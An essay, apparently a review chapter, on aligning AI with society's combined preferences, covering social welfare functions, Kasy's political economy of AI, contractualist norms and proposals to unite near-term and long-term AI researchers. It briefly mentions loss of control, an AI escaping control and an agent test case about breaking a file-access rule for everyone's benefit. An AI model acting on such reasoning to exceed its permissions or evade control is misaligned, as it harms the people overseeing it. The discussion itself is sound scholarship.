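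Researchers can define both problems the same way and still lack a shared method for studying them. An auditor can test a résumé filter for bias by sending it identical applications under different names, but there is no way to check what humanity would want if it knew more.

### From a complete ranking to what nearly everyone accepts

Korinek and Balwit begin with an ideal case in which society has complete preferences, meaning it can rank any two options the system might face, and also builds, runs and fully controls the system. Society would then be the operator, so social alignment would be the same as direct alignment. A perfectly altruistic operator could also achieve social alignment, but he would become a dictator if he misjudged what society wanted or if society changed its mind. Korinek and Balwit consider this a significant risk wherever no democratic process can correct him.

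Economists often represent a complete ranking with a social welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for a society based on its members' welfare. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's welfare with equal weight. A maximin function, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the welfare of the worst-off person.

Suppose an employer can choose between three hiring programs, and the choice affects the employer, one applicant from a majority group and one from a minority group. The table gives invented welfare scores from 0 to 10.

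| Program | Employer | Majority applicant | Minority applicant | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: copies past hiring decisions | 10 | 6 | 1 | 17 | 1 |
| B: corrects for bias in those decisions | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 | 4 |
| C: also has a person review every rejection | 5 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 5 |

The employer does best with A. The utilitarian function selects B, which has the highest total, and the maximin function selects C, whose lowest score is higher than A's or B's. The utilitarian result also depends on the size of each group. With 100 majority applicants and one minority applicant, a change that raised each majority applicant's score by 0.1 and lowered the minority applicant's by 4 would raise the total by 6.

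Korinek and Balwit warn that such functions usually depend only on outcomes and may leave out duties that society thinks important. The functions also require a complete ranking, which Arrow's theorem implies society generally cannot derive from its members' rankings. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a partial ordering, which includes only the comparisons that people widely agree on. They call an AI system socially aligned if it never contradicts one of these comparisons. In the example, nearly everyone might agree that B and C are better than A, because A discriminates, but disagree about whether C is worth its cost. The employer could then use either B or C, and would presumably choose B, which would give the minority applicant 4 instead of 5.

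Rights are one way to put such limited agreement into practice. They guarantee certain things to everyone and leave other choices open. Korinek and Balwit give the examples of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection law, which lets people see the information that organisations hold about them.

They would accept "near-universal agreement" instead of unanimity, but this does not always produce a consistent ordering. Suppose the threshold is 95%, and 95% of people prefer X to Y and 95% prefer Y to Z. If different people dissent each time, perhaps only 90% prefer X to Z, which misses the threshold even though it follows from two comparisons that met it. Cycles are less of a danger. In a cycle of *m* options, each person can accept at most *m* − 1 of the *m* comparisons, so all of them can have 95% support only if the cycle has at least 20 options.

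To enforce the agreed choices, Korinek and Balwit suggest assessing the effects of AI systems in advance, as governments do for the environmental effects of a new road. A tax on tracking people could fund compensation for those tracked. The two also want society to impose some rules directly on AI systems as well as on operators, and argue that a lender's algorithm is easier to check for bias than a loan officer was. The audit in *Gender Shades* supports this argument, but the dialect experiments found prejudice that direct questions about race did not reveal. A company could therefore pass an official test for bias while its system went on discriminating.

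### Whose welfare counts and who sets the objective

An AI system maximises one measurable objective, but the people it affects have many different objectives, so almost any system creates winners and losers. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, builds a theory on this conflict. To judge a small change in a system, Kasy, an economist, adds up its effects on each person's welfare *V*, multiplied by a weight *ω* that shows how much that person's welfare counts:

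change in social welfare = *ω*₁Δ*V*₁ + *ω*₂Δ*V*₂ + … + *ωₙ*Δ*Vₙ*

An egalitarian gives more weight to people who are badly off. If we simply add up money, an extra euro for a billionaire counts as much as one for someone who is starving.

Kasy also works backwards from the choices a society has made to the weights that would justify them, and treats those weights as a measure of power. In the hiring example, moving from program A to program B lowers the employer's welfare by 2 and raises the majority applicant's by 1 and the minority applicant's by 3. If the two applicants have equal weight, an employer who keeps A acts as if his own welfare counts more than twice as much as either applicant's. By the same arithmetic, C is better than B only if the minority applicant's welfare counts more than four times as much as each of the others'.

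For discrimination, Kasy prefers this approach to the usual fairness measures, which are based on some idea of merit, such as how much a worker would add to profits. Under these measures, a system is unfair if it treats groups differently in ways that merit does not justify. Suppose an employer predicts perfectly who would be profitable and hires exactly those people, who make up 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 20 of 100 from another group that had worse schools. This hiring satisfies the measures despite the unequal result. On Kasy's account, perfect prediction could leave society worse off, because more accurate prediction typically leads to more unequal treatment, even though it looks like an ideal as one of the exceptions to the impossibility results for fairness.

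This criticism applies better to hiring than to medicine, where "merit" can mean how ill someone is and treating equally ill patients equally may be close to what is best for welfare. Welfare is also harder to measure than error rates, because an auditor has to estimate how each person would have fared under a different decision.

On privacy, Kasy argues that protecting each person's data separately leaves out an important harm. In an invented example, an insurer has 1,000 patients, 100 of them at high risk of a disease. It pays each patient $20 to use their medical records and learns which publicly known traits predict the disease. It then raises premiums by $450 for the high-risk patients and cuts them by $50 for the rest. Each high-risk patient loses $430 overall. A high-risk patient who refused to sell would lose $450 instead, because the insurer can learn the same pattern from the other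 999.

Economists call this effect a data externality. Differential privacy cannot prevent it, because the insurer can still learn the general pattern. Kasy says the method does very little harm to machine learning, although the experiments on private training suggest that small groups can bear more of that harm. As a remedy, Kasy proposes that the people affected decide together what anyone may collect. But in this example 900 of the 1,000 patients gain $70 each, so a majority vote could easily approve the scheme, while it would fail under welfare weights that favour the sick. The two parts of Kasy's theory, a concern for the worst off and democratic control, can therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

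Kasy regards many alignment problems as conflicts between the people who set a system's objective and everyone else. A social network that maximises clicks on advertisements may serve its owners perfectly while harming teenagers' mental health. If an employment agency's software maximises the share of proposed matches that lead to a job, and the agency penalises people who refuse a match, the software may push people into work below their skills. Inferring what people value from their behaviour, as Russell proposes, would not solve this, because a system cannot account for an outcome that nobody has measured.

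The Twitter audit fits this account well, because the algorithm's objective was the company's, not its users'. Dialect prejudice fits less well, because no company made it an objective, and models can retain biases from pretraining. Kasy treats an AI system's inner workings as secondary and thinks the public can debate the system if people know its objective, its possible actions and "possibly the data used". For a language model, people would certainly need to know about the data.

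Kasy expects little from companies' voluntary ethics, because companies mainly pursue profit. Pressure has to come from outside, through unions, journalists, courts and regulators. Workers, for example, should have a say in what data their employer collects and what its software maximises.

### Norms for each role instead of combined preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making people's combined preferences the target at all. They argue that a rater who marks a reply as harmful is judging it by a standard, and may not be saying anything about what she would enjoy. If most users tell a company they would like a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, their answers are good evidence about what they would enjoy, but don't show whether the chatbot should write them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might reasonably have a veto.

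They also doubt that anyone could build a single system to satisfy humanity's combined preferences. Like a central planner, it would be unable to gather and process enough information about what everyone wants, a problem economists have long identified. Developers also have little incentive to build it, because they answer to investors and governments. A company that tried would probably end up imposing its own values, with a great deal of power to do so.

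Their alternative is to ask what role each AI system has, then negotiate standards for that role with the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should help its user but refuse to harm others on the user's behalf. *Positive Alignment* (2026) extends the idea to a tutor, which should follow the professional ethics of teaching, and a mediator, which should be fair and impartial. A system needs much less information to follow a limited set of norms than to infer everybody's preferences.

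This approach is a form of contractualism, the view that rules are justified if the people who live under them could agree to them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a version in which developers should be able to justify a standard to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. One person with a good objection could then block a rule that everyone else likes, which protects small minorities more than voting or adding up preferences would. For judgements about harm, they suggest choosing raters from the people most directly affected, or in some cases giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

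Agreed norms and aggregation can work together, as they did at the food charity, where participants helped decide how much each group's votes counted under the Borda rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can accept this, because they think a single score is reasonable for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. They object to using one score for everything a general system does.

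Agreeing on a norm does not ensure that a system follows it. Telling models to rate dialects fairly, for example, had inconsistent results. Norms also change. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that preference training sets a system's standards when the company collects its data, and that these standards do not update automatically after release. A company that relied on negotiated norms would need a way to renegotiate them.

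### Agreements that nobody has time to negotiate

An AI system that makes thousands of decisions a day cannot gather the affected people to negotiate each one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that it could follow norms people would agree to if they did negotiate. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) explains how a system might estimate such an agreement with a reasonable amount of computation. It would apply an existing rule in easy cases and simulate a negotiation between the affected people in unusual or serious ones. For example, if a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but every neighbour has agreed to a late New Year's Eve party, the system could work out that the rule's purpose allows an exception.

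One way to define the best agreement uses a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The system works out how much each person would gain compared with having no agreement, and multiplies the gains:

mutual benefit = Δ*u*₁ × Δ*u*₂ × … × Δ*uₙ*

If one person gains nothing from a deal, the product is zero and the deal scores badly, however much the others gain. The system would then choose the method of reasoning with the highest expected benefit after a deduction for the time and computing it uses.

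Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models with 240 cases that an AI agent might meet. In half of them, breaking a common rule would benefit everyone involved. For instance, an agent might need to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator nobody can reach. Models that reasoned only from rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a negotiation were almost always right but produced the most text. Models told to begin by choosing a method came between the two, and the smallest model benefited most from this instruction.

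"Right" here means that a model's answer matched the researchers' own answer about what a simulated bargain would recommend. The experiment shows that models can follow the method, but it gives no evidence that real people, who have no chance to object in a simulation, would accept the results. Simulation is also risky for groups that models already misjudge. Elle found that asking reward models to take a particular group's view did not overcome the models' biases, so a simulated member of that group might accept terms that a real one would refuse.

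The formula's result also depends heavily on what would happen without an agreement. In the hiring example, suppose the employer would otherwise read applications by hand, giving the employer 4, the majority applicant 5 and the minority applicant 0. The gains from program A are then 6, 1 and 1, with a product of 6. For B they are 4, 2 and 4, with a product of 32, and for C they are 1, 1 and 5, with a product of 5, so B is the best agreement. But if the employer already uses A and can simply keep it, B and C both make the employer worse off than having no agreement. The minority applicant then stays at 1 unless somebody compensates the employer or a law, such as a ban on biased hiring software, removes the option of keeping A.

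Other researchers want to use actual contracts. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a system of legal contracts for governing companies' AI agents, and presents it as a way to put contractualist alignment into practice without relying on an agent's benevolence. Such contracts could clarify an agent's duties to its users and business partners. But a job applicant whom the agent rejects is usually not a party to them, and Korinek and Balwit had such people in mind when they wrote about externalities.

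### Whether the advice changes for transformative AI

Norms are hard to negotiate if the world changes quickly. When Tan Zhi-Xuan presented an early version of the norm-based approach in 2022, a reader objected that human rules work because the people who follow them share habits, morals and limitations, and live among other humans. Rules about lobbying, for example, may depend on a balance between some people's power to persuade and others' power to resist, and AI could upset that balance.

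Zhi-Xuan replied that in the near to medium term AI would mostly help people with existing work, so existing laws or extensions of them could govern it. Success at that stage would give society time to adjust its norms before AI ran most of the economy. Zhi-Xuan conceded that this was a big assumption and that the objection would be very relevant if the transition were more abrupt, but thought that learning everyone's preferences would then be even harder. Even if one company built transformative AI first, Zhi-Xuan would want the company to introduce its systems gradually, in roles that society already understood and governed well.

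That last suggestion depends on the company's restraint, which is awkward because the approach's advantage is that it does not need unusually benevolent developers. The forecasts of November 2026 also make it harder to assume a gradual transition. If Lifland and colleagues are right that companies will have superhuman AI researchers in 2027, there may be little time to negotiate norms for the systems that follow. Zhi-Xuan's plan is more realistic if Kapoor and colleagues are right that people and institutions will slow AI's effects. This theory therefore depends more on AI timelines than the other two do.

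Korinek and Balwit apply the same definitions to a music recommender and a superhuman machine. They think alignment becomes more important as people delegate more decisions, with higher stakes and less oversight, and that rules placed directly on AI systems become more important as those systems gain discretion. They also regard current failures, such as biased decisions, as a warning about how badly society might handle stronger systems. But they observe that larger groups agree on less. A transformative system would affect all of humanity, so people would agree on the fewest instructions for the most powerful system. They suggest a few areas of near-universal agreement, including avoiding human extinction and keeping people involved in the most momentous decisions of autonomous weapons.

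Kasy explicitly leaves out the possibility that AI will improve itself explosively. The theory still applies to more capable systems, because a badly chosen objective does more damage when a system is better at maximising it. For some uses Kasy would not deploy a powerful optimiser at all, just as employers avoid tying all of a teacher's pay to test scores. The advice is the same for current and future systems, but elections and workplace agreements could be too slow if a system changed society within a year or two.

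### Who decides what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit leave it to governance to establish what society wants, and do not say how close to unanimous the agreement must be. They expect society to agree that it should not discriminate against minorities "even if a small fraction of the population disagrees". Ignoring the dissenters protects the minority in that case, but in other cases the dissenters could be the minority. Counting votes does not show whether dissenters want to discriminate or would be hurt by the rule. With a threshold of 95%, for example, a rule could pass even if every member of a group that made up 3% of the population opposed it.

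Rights are supposed to help in the second case. But Korinek and Balwit describe rights as something society also agrees on, so a group may lack a right for the same reason it loses a vote. The vote on the public constitution could overlook a small minority in the same way.

Kasy wants control to rest especially with the people whom a system affects in important ways. This would give the high-risk patients more influence over the insurer than a national referendum would, but someone still has to decide which effects are important. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal requires someone to decide which objections are reasonable. That is easy when a group objects to slurs, and much harder when two religious communities each object to how a chatbot describes the other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let each group use its own system when people cannot agree and the system has little effect on outsiders.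 When a system seriously harms others, they acknowledge that disagreement could lead to conflict or exploitation, and hope that people will at least negotiate minimal safety standards.

An agreement can also be unjust even when everyone follows its rules. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) warns that social norms and group preferences may themselves contain exclusion or domination, so a designer who has described a community's norms still has to decide whether to endorse them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object to contractualism on these grounds, arguing that if the parties to a negotiation hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse those values. In a place where most people accept bribery, for instance, a system that followed local norms might help its users pay bribes.

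Kazeev and Phan would instead train AI systems to be competent within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let people's values differ only within those limits. This would protect people from some majorities. For example, a model that inferred guilt from a defendant's dialect would presumably fail a test of accuracy. But Kasy's example of perfect prediction shows that an accurate system can still leave a disadvantaged group worse off. How much requiring lawfulness protects people also depends on the laws. Kazeev and Phan treat unjust laws as a separate problem, but a minority excluded by law would need protection from those laws first.

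## Proposals for working together despite disagreement about timing

People can cooperate without agreeing on a theory or a forecast. Someone who audits hiring software and someone who fears human extinction may want the same test, law or conference for different reasons. Several proposals rely on this, and since 2025 a few groups have tried to cooperate this way.

### Fairness research as preparation for later rules

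The most detailed argument of this kind is Andrew Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020). Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, wanted computer scientists to help prevent human extinction and similarly grave outcomes. He thought too much of their work concerned one person and one AI system. Even if every system does what its user wants, many people, companies and systems acting at once could produce a disaster.

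The argument starts from what Critch calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure on AI to produce or avoid some effect on society. For example, people may demand that AI technology be fair, or that it not lead to human extinction. Lawmakers rarely insist on something that looks technically impossible, so a company can resist a demand by saying that nobody knows how to meet it. That excuse works well if the necessary methods are ten years of research away, less well if they are one year away, and badly if they already exist. Researchers can therefore make a demand easier to enforce by working out in advance how to meet it, as long as they don't exaggerate their progress.

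On this view, an engineer who makes a lending program fairer also contributes to existential safety, whether or not she cares about it. She shows that AI can be made to meet a public demand, which strengthens the case for governing AI. Critch thought research on social choice was even more important, because it prepared for a demand that had not yet arisen.

Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of 10 and called the scores "entirely subjective". The table shows the scores for five of these areas, including interpretability, the effort to explain how a system reaches its decisions.

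| Research area | Simplest setting | Helpfulness to existential safety | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | One person, one system | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fairness | Many people, one system | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Many people, one system | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | One person, one system | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | Many people, many systems | 8 | 7 | 5 |

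Critch scored the two parts of preference-aggregation research separately, giving a 1 to learning what a person wants and a 7 to combining what many people want, although RLHF does both at once. He scored preference learning so low because he expected companies to use it mainly to model customers well enough to sell them things. He also thought progress in aligning AI with individual users would bring powerful systems into use sooner, leaving less time to negotiate treaties.

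The 7 for social choice depends on a longer chain of predictions. Once companies can build powerful AI that does what each user wants, they will face pressure to sell it widely. Society will then change too fast for people to follow, and only other algorithms will be able to hold these systems to account. People need to agree first on the principles those algorithms will enforce. Critch called it a "terrible idea" to leave that decision to future AI, because people would be less able to check whether its answers were reasonable. He conceded that existing methods of social choice fell far short of what was needed.

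Critch gave accountability an 8 partly because of a comparison with medicine. A drug company must get certified before making synthetic viruses, follow safety protocols, and allow outside audits. Critch saw no comparable rules in 2020 for a company developing dangerous AI in private. He hoped researchers who learned to ask whether a program was accountable would then ask the same about the company that made it.

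### Objections from Critch's readers

In the comments on Critch's essay, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, doubted that the problem called for computer science. He argued that if a method can align AI with one person, a firm or a government can use it too, and that AI systems representing individuals can take part in markets and democracies. The task would then be to improve those institutions, and computer scientists may not be the best people to do it. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's individual power could make society less stable. He thought systems also had to be transparent and recognisably fair, or people would fight over what the systems were doing.

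Christiano raised another difficulty, which affects all research on aggregation. If AI gives one group far more power than everyone else, that group may have little reason to combine everyone's preferences. A published voting rule shows that sharing control is possible, but it doesn't help anyone insist on it. Critch's mechanism needs a government that can still enforce its demands.

Rohin Shah challenged the low score for preference learning on Critch's own terms. He argued that most public demands will be vague, such as that a system be fair, and that engineers will have to turn them into a training signal. Learning from people's comparisons is one of the main ways to do that. If Shah is right, preference learning would help companies meet the demands Critch cares about, and a score of 1 is hard to defend.

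Daniel Filan objected that many public demands are unjust or useless. Established companies sometimes capture a regulator and obtain rules that mainly burden new competitors, and research that made such rules easier to enforce would do harm. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands. He still valued the European Union's data protection law, because it established that governments may limit what companies' systems can reason about.

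Vanessa Kosoy was not convinced that aligning AI with society should come first. She thought the right order depends on how fast each kind of alignment would advance anyway, how hard each is, and whether anyone can align AI with a whole society before learning to align it with one person.

### What remains on a shorter timeline

Critch asked researchers to anticipate demands that would arise over the next 10 to 30 years. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues that AI will surpass the best human researchers in 2027 leaves much less time. Suppose a method for protecting minorities in chatbot training takes two years to develop, a legislature takes two more to require it, and companies then get a year to comply. If work began in January 2027, companies would have to comply by January 2032, or by January 2030 if the method already existed. Both dates are too late for a system that transforms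 society in 2028, but they may be early enough if institutions slow AI's effects as much as Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect.

If the timeline is very short, Critch's argument mainly supports demands that existing methods can meet. Auditors know how to measure unequal error rates, and the public constitution showed that a company can train a chatbot on principles people voted for. A company could adopt either practice in its next training run without waiting for a law. Research on entirely new ways to combine preferences is harder to justify on these grounds if it will take years.

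The lawyers Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) make a similar argument about legislation in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. Once a law on present-day harms exists, they argue, legislators can amend it to deal with a new threat instead of starting from nothing. If the law requires the government to screen models before release, regulators may also spot dangerous ones. Efforts against present-day harms can benefit too, since people who rarely think about discrimination or privacy may back broad regulation because they fear a catastrophe.

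But screening finds only the problems it tests for. A regulator who measures error rates for each ethnic group won't discover that a model can help design a weapon, unless the law also provides the staff and authority to check. People who pay attention to one kind of risk don't automatically pay attention to another, as the gaps in most AI companies' safety frameworks show.

### Sorting researchers by what they want AI for

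In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Seth Baum proposed replacing the division between presentists and futurists with one between "societalists", who want AI to benefit society, and "intellectualists", who pursue it for its scientific interest. Societalists could still disagree about which effects matter most, but they would stop spending their energy arguing about timing.

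Baum noticed that people on both sides of the old division may share the moral premise that all lives count equally. Under that premise, racial bias in criminal sentencing is wrong. But the premise can also lead someone to neglect that bias and work on long-term risks, if it extends to future lives and there could be far more of them.

Baum suggested that societalists begin by making concern for society normal among AI researchers. They could start with discrimination or the safety of medical AI, because other researchers already accept that these matter, and the habit might last until the systems that are now distant are built. They could also work on technical problems that arise at every level of AI capability. Both factions praised his example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which is about preventing unintended harm. Societalists could also push for permanent government jobs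 for people who understand AI, because their knowledge would be useful whatever kind of AI arrives.

Baum's grouping leaves out profit as a motive, though a company may build AI for money, with little interest in either science or society. The grouping also leaves open how to combine conflicting preferences, which is the subject of aggregation research. Two societalists could disagree, for example, about whether society benefits in the earlier insurer example, where most patients gain a little and the sick lose much more. Baum treats such disagreements as ordinary politics, to be handled by bargaining and compromise, and doesn't discuss formal ways of combining preferences.

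The regrouping does not seem to have caught on, since the dispute over the 2023 pause letter divided people much as before. Baum (2020), in *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, tried another way to bring the two sides together, proposing that medium-term AI matters to both. If the shortest current forecasts are right, there may be very little medium term left to study.

### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

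Legislators often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Constitutional lawyers call this an incompletely theorized agreement, and such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. In 2021, two AI policy researchers proposed using them to unite people concerned with near-term AI and people concerned with long-term AI. Others had already called for cooperation. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, for example, argues that researchers on each set of issues have good reasons to take the other seriously.

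The method suits problems that need action before anyone can settle the dispute about them. One person may worry that companies manipulate their customers, and another that a future regime could use AI to make its own values permanent. Both might support limits on systems that shape people's opinions without their knowledge. The two researchers saw similar opportunities for agreement on disinformation, military AI and the publication of research that criminals could misuse. They feared that if the field kept quarrelling, politicians would treat it as a collection of interest groups. Their preferred model was the scientists who agreed on concrete policy goals during the Cold War and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

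The method could also fit preference aggregation, though this was not among their examples. A researcher who studies dialect prejudice might want companies to publish who their raters are and how they combine the ratings, because an average can hide a minority's objections. Someone worried about superintelligence might want the same information to see whose values a powerful system will have. Both could support the same disclosure law without agreeing on which danger is greater. They would probably disagree if the law also had to set how much weight a minority's ratings should get.

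The two researchers acknowledged several weaknesses. An agreement may collapse when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out what it depended on. A quick agreement on one policy can also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. People may also settle for a principle too vague to commit anyone, such as that developers should act responsibly, when they needed a certificate with specified tests.

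Broad agreement is easier to reach than specific agreement. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, names two conditions for benefiting from AI. People must keep "meaningful agency" while living alongside it, and rival powers must remain stable enough to make that possible. Few people on either side would reject these conditions, but the two sides may well disagree again when a government has to say what meaningful agency requires.

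### Shared tests, venues and methods

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, lists fifteen research proposals, starting with preference aggregation. The proposals are based mostly on discussions at a 2023 workshop in Berkeley. "Sociotechnical" here means studying an AI system together with the people and institutions around it.

They want researchers to develop ways of combining preferences that are precise enough to write in code, and cite the food charity's vote and the public constitution as precedents. But they say that no formula can settle the moral choices it depends on, such as who should have a say. So these methods would have to operate inside larger institutions, which might give some participants a veto.

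Another proposal would require developers to ask many different groups about a powerful system's fairness and safety before releasing it. Some harms appear in one group before they reach the wider population, and members of that group may understand the causes best. So even someone who cares only about large-scale safety has a reason to listen to people who face discrimination now.

Curtis and colleagues also warn against "democracy washing", and say that public deliberation needs real power over decisions. The warning points to a problem with Critch's mechanism. A company that trains a chatbot on rules the public chose shows that a law requiring this would be feasible, but it may also persuade legislators that no law is necessary.

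The people at these discussions already wanted to collaborate, and the organisers dropped proposals that got little support. The agenda therefore shows what the participants could agree on, which may be more than their communities would accept. It also lists evaluation of the reward models used in RLHF. Researchers have since tested such models for dialect prejudice, though the agenda may well not have influenced them.

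Roytburg and Miller recommend shared tests, such as a benchmark that a model passes only if it both resists attempts to get around its safeguards and treats groups fairly. A model could pass such a benchmark by refusing to answer any question about race or crime, so the test would also have to measure how useful the model is to each group.

They also want conferences to organise joint sessions and doctoral workshops that require technical and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both fields. This could help people who would otherwise never meet. But it would directly raise the number of co-authorships between the communities. Roytburg and Miller use that number to measure the divide, so their measure could improve even if people's research stayed the same.

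Finally, Roytburg and Miller suggest that the two communities exchange methods. Safety researchers have tools for examining a model's internal activity, which auditors could use to look for bias. Sun and colleagues did something like this when they traced how a model represented the words "black" and "white". In return, ethics researchers could use participatory design to help establish which human values a system should follow. Roytburg and Miller don't mention preference aggregation in their recommendations, but using participatory design this way would require it, because someone has to choose a rule for combining participants' answers if they disagree.

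### An international report and a joint conference

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the writing of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 outside experts advised the writers, and over 30 countries and international bodies nominated some of them. The report aims for agreement on evidence and, as the law firm Trowers notes, makes no specific policy recommendations. Governments can therefore accept the findings and still disagree about what to do, which is the reverse of agreeing on a policy for different reasons.

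The report covers both risks that have already caused documented harm and uncertain ones that could be severe. According to Computer Weekly, it discusses AI's effect on the share of income that goes to workers, as well as malicious use, malfunctions and loss of control. But it covers only the most capable general-purpose systems and the "emerging risks" that arise at the frontier of their capabilities. The face-analysis programs in *Gender Shades* fall outside this scope because they did only one job. Prejudice in a chatbot is harder to classify, because the chatbot is a general-purpose system but much older models had the same prejudice.

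The writers set out to assess what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. How a system should combine people's preferences is not one of their main questions, though it could come up under risk management.

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) aims to bring the two communities together at one conference. Roytburg and Miller praise it for including safety, ethics and alignment in its mission, but note that its call for papers still tends to put these topics in separate tracks. People who agree that both subjects belong at the same event can therefore still have little reason to attend each other's sessions. Roytburg and Miller do not say whether preference aggregation belongs in the programme. It could reasonably go under either alignment or ethics, so separate tracks might divide even the people who study it.

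### AlgorithmWatch's doubts about dialogue

AlgorithmWatch, an advocacy organisation that investigates automated decisions, accepts part of what these proposals ask. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously, including those from increasingly powerful models. But they think genuine dialogue is impossible as long as longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, set priorities by multiplying small probabilities by enormous numbers of future people.

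Suppose a project has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, and a trillion people could live in the future. Its expected benefit is a million lives, so it would rank above a project certain to save 100,000 people today, and above most work on discrimination or privacy. Loi and colleagues object that such probabilities are personal judgements, unlike the measured frequencies of coin flips. They add that the calculation leaves no room for rights.

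This objection is strong against choosing every priority by expected value, but weaker against cooperating on a particular policy. Two people can support the same audit requirement without accepting each other's moral calculations. Short timelines weaken the objection further, because dangerous AI that arrived within a few years would threaten people alive now, so taking it seriously would not require counting future generations.

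Loi and colleagues also offer an argument that a longtermist could accept. Human rights violations can erode democracy, which may leave a society unable to coordinate against a threat to its survival. They think longtermists neglect this chain of events because it is harder to model than a machine escaping control.

The position paper calls for inclusive governance and attention to the communities that AI affects. AlgorithmWatch is developing methods that draw on diverse views to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights. However, Loi and colleagues do not discuss how to combine conflicting views, so the paper addresses preference aggregation only indirectly.

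### A joint statement by forecasters who disagree

In November 2025, two teams known for opposite views about timing published a joint list of eleven points they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The idea came from a workshop that July, where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to their surprise, found none.

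They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that nothing would be normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their cooperation was therefore based partly on a shared forecast for the next few years, though they disagreed about what would follow.

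On policy, they wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate systems during and after training, and governments to build enough expertise to follow the industry. They called for stronger protection for whistleblowers and said that current AI should not control critical systems on its own. They still disagreed about superhuman AI. *AI 2027* predicted that other means of control would fail without alignment, while Kapoor and Narayanan put more trust in them.

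None of the eleven points published by Asterisk, an online magazine, is specifically about discrimination or privacy. The auditors could measure unequal treatment, but under the statement they would only evaluate safety. The statement also omits preference aggregation. It describes alignment as making AI behave according to "our values and expectations" but does not specify what a system should do when people's values differ.

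The shared forecast did not last. The statement gives median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035 from the three *AI 2027* authors. A year later, Lifland and colleagues published their much shorter timelines.

Support for transparency has lasted longer, at least among the forecasters with short timelines. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by forcing AI laboratories to be more open. They also wanted to spread power across more companies and countries. That might give more people influence over AI, but each company or government would still have to decide how to weigh the preferences of the people its systems affect.
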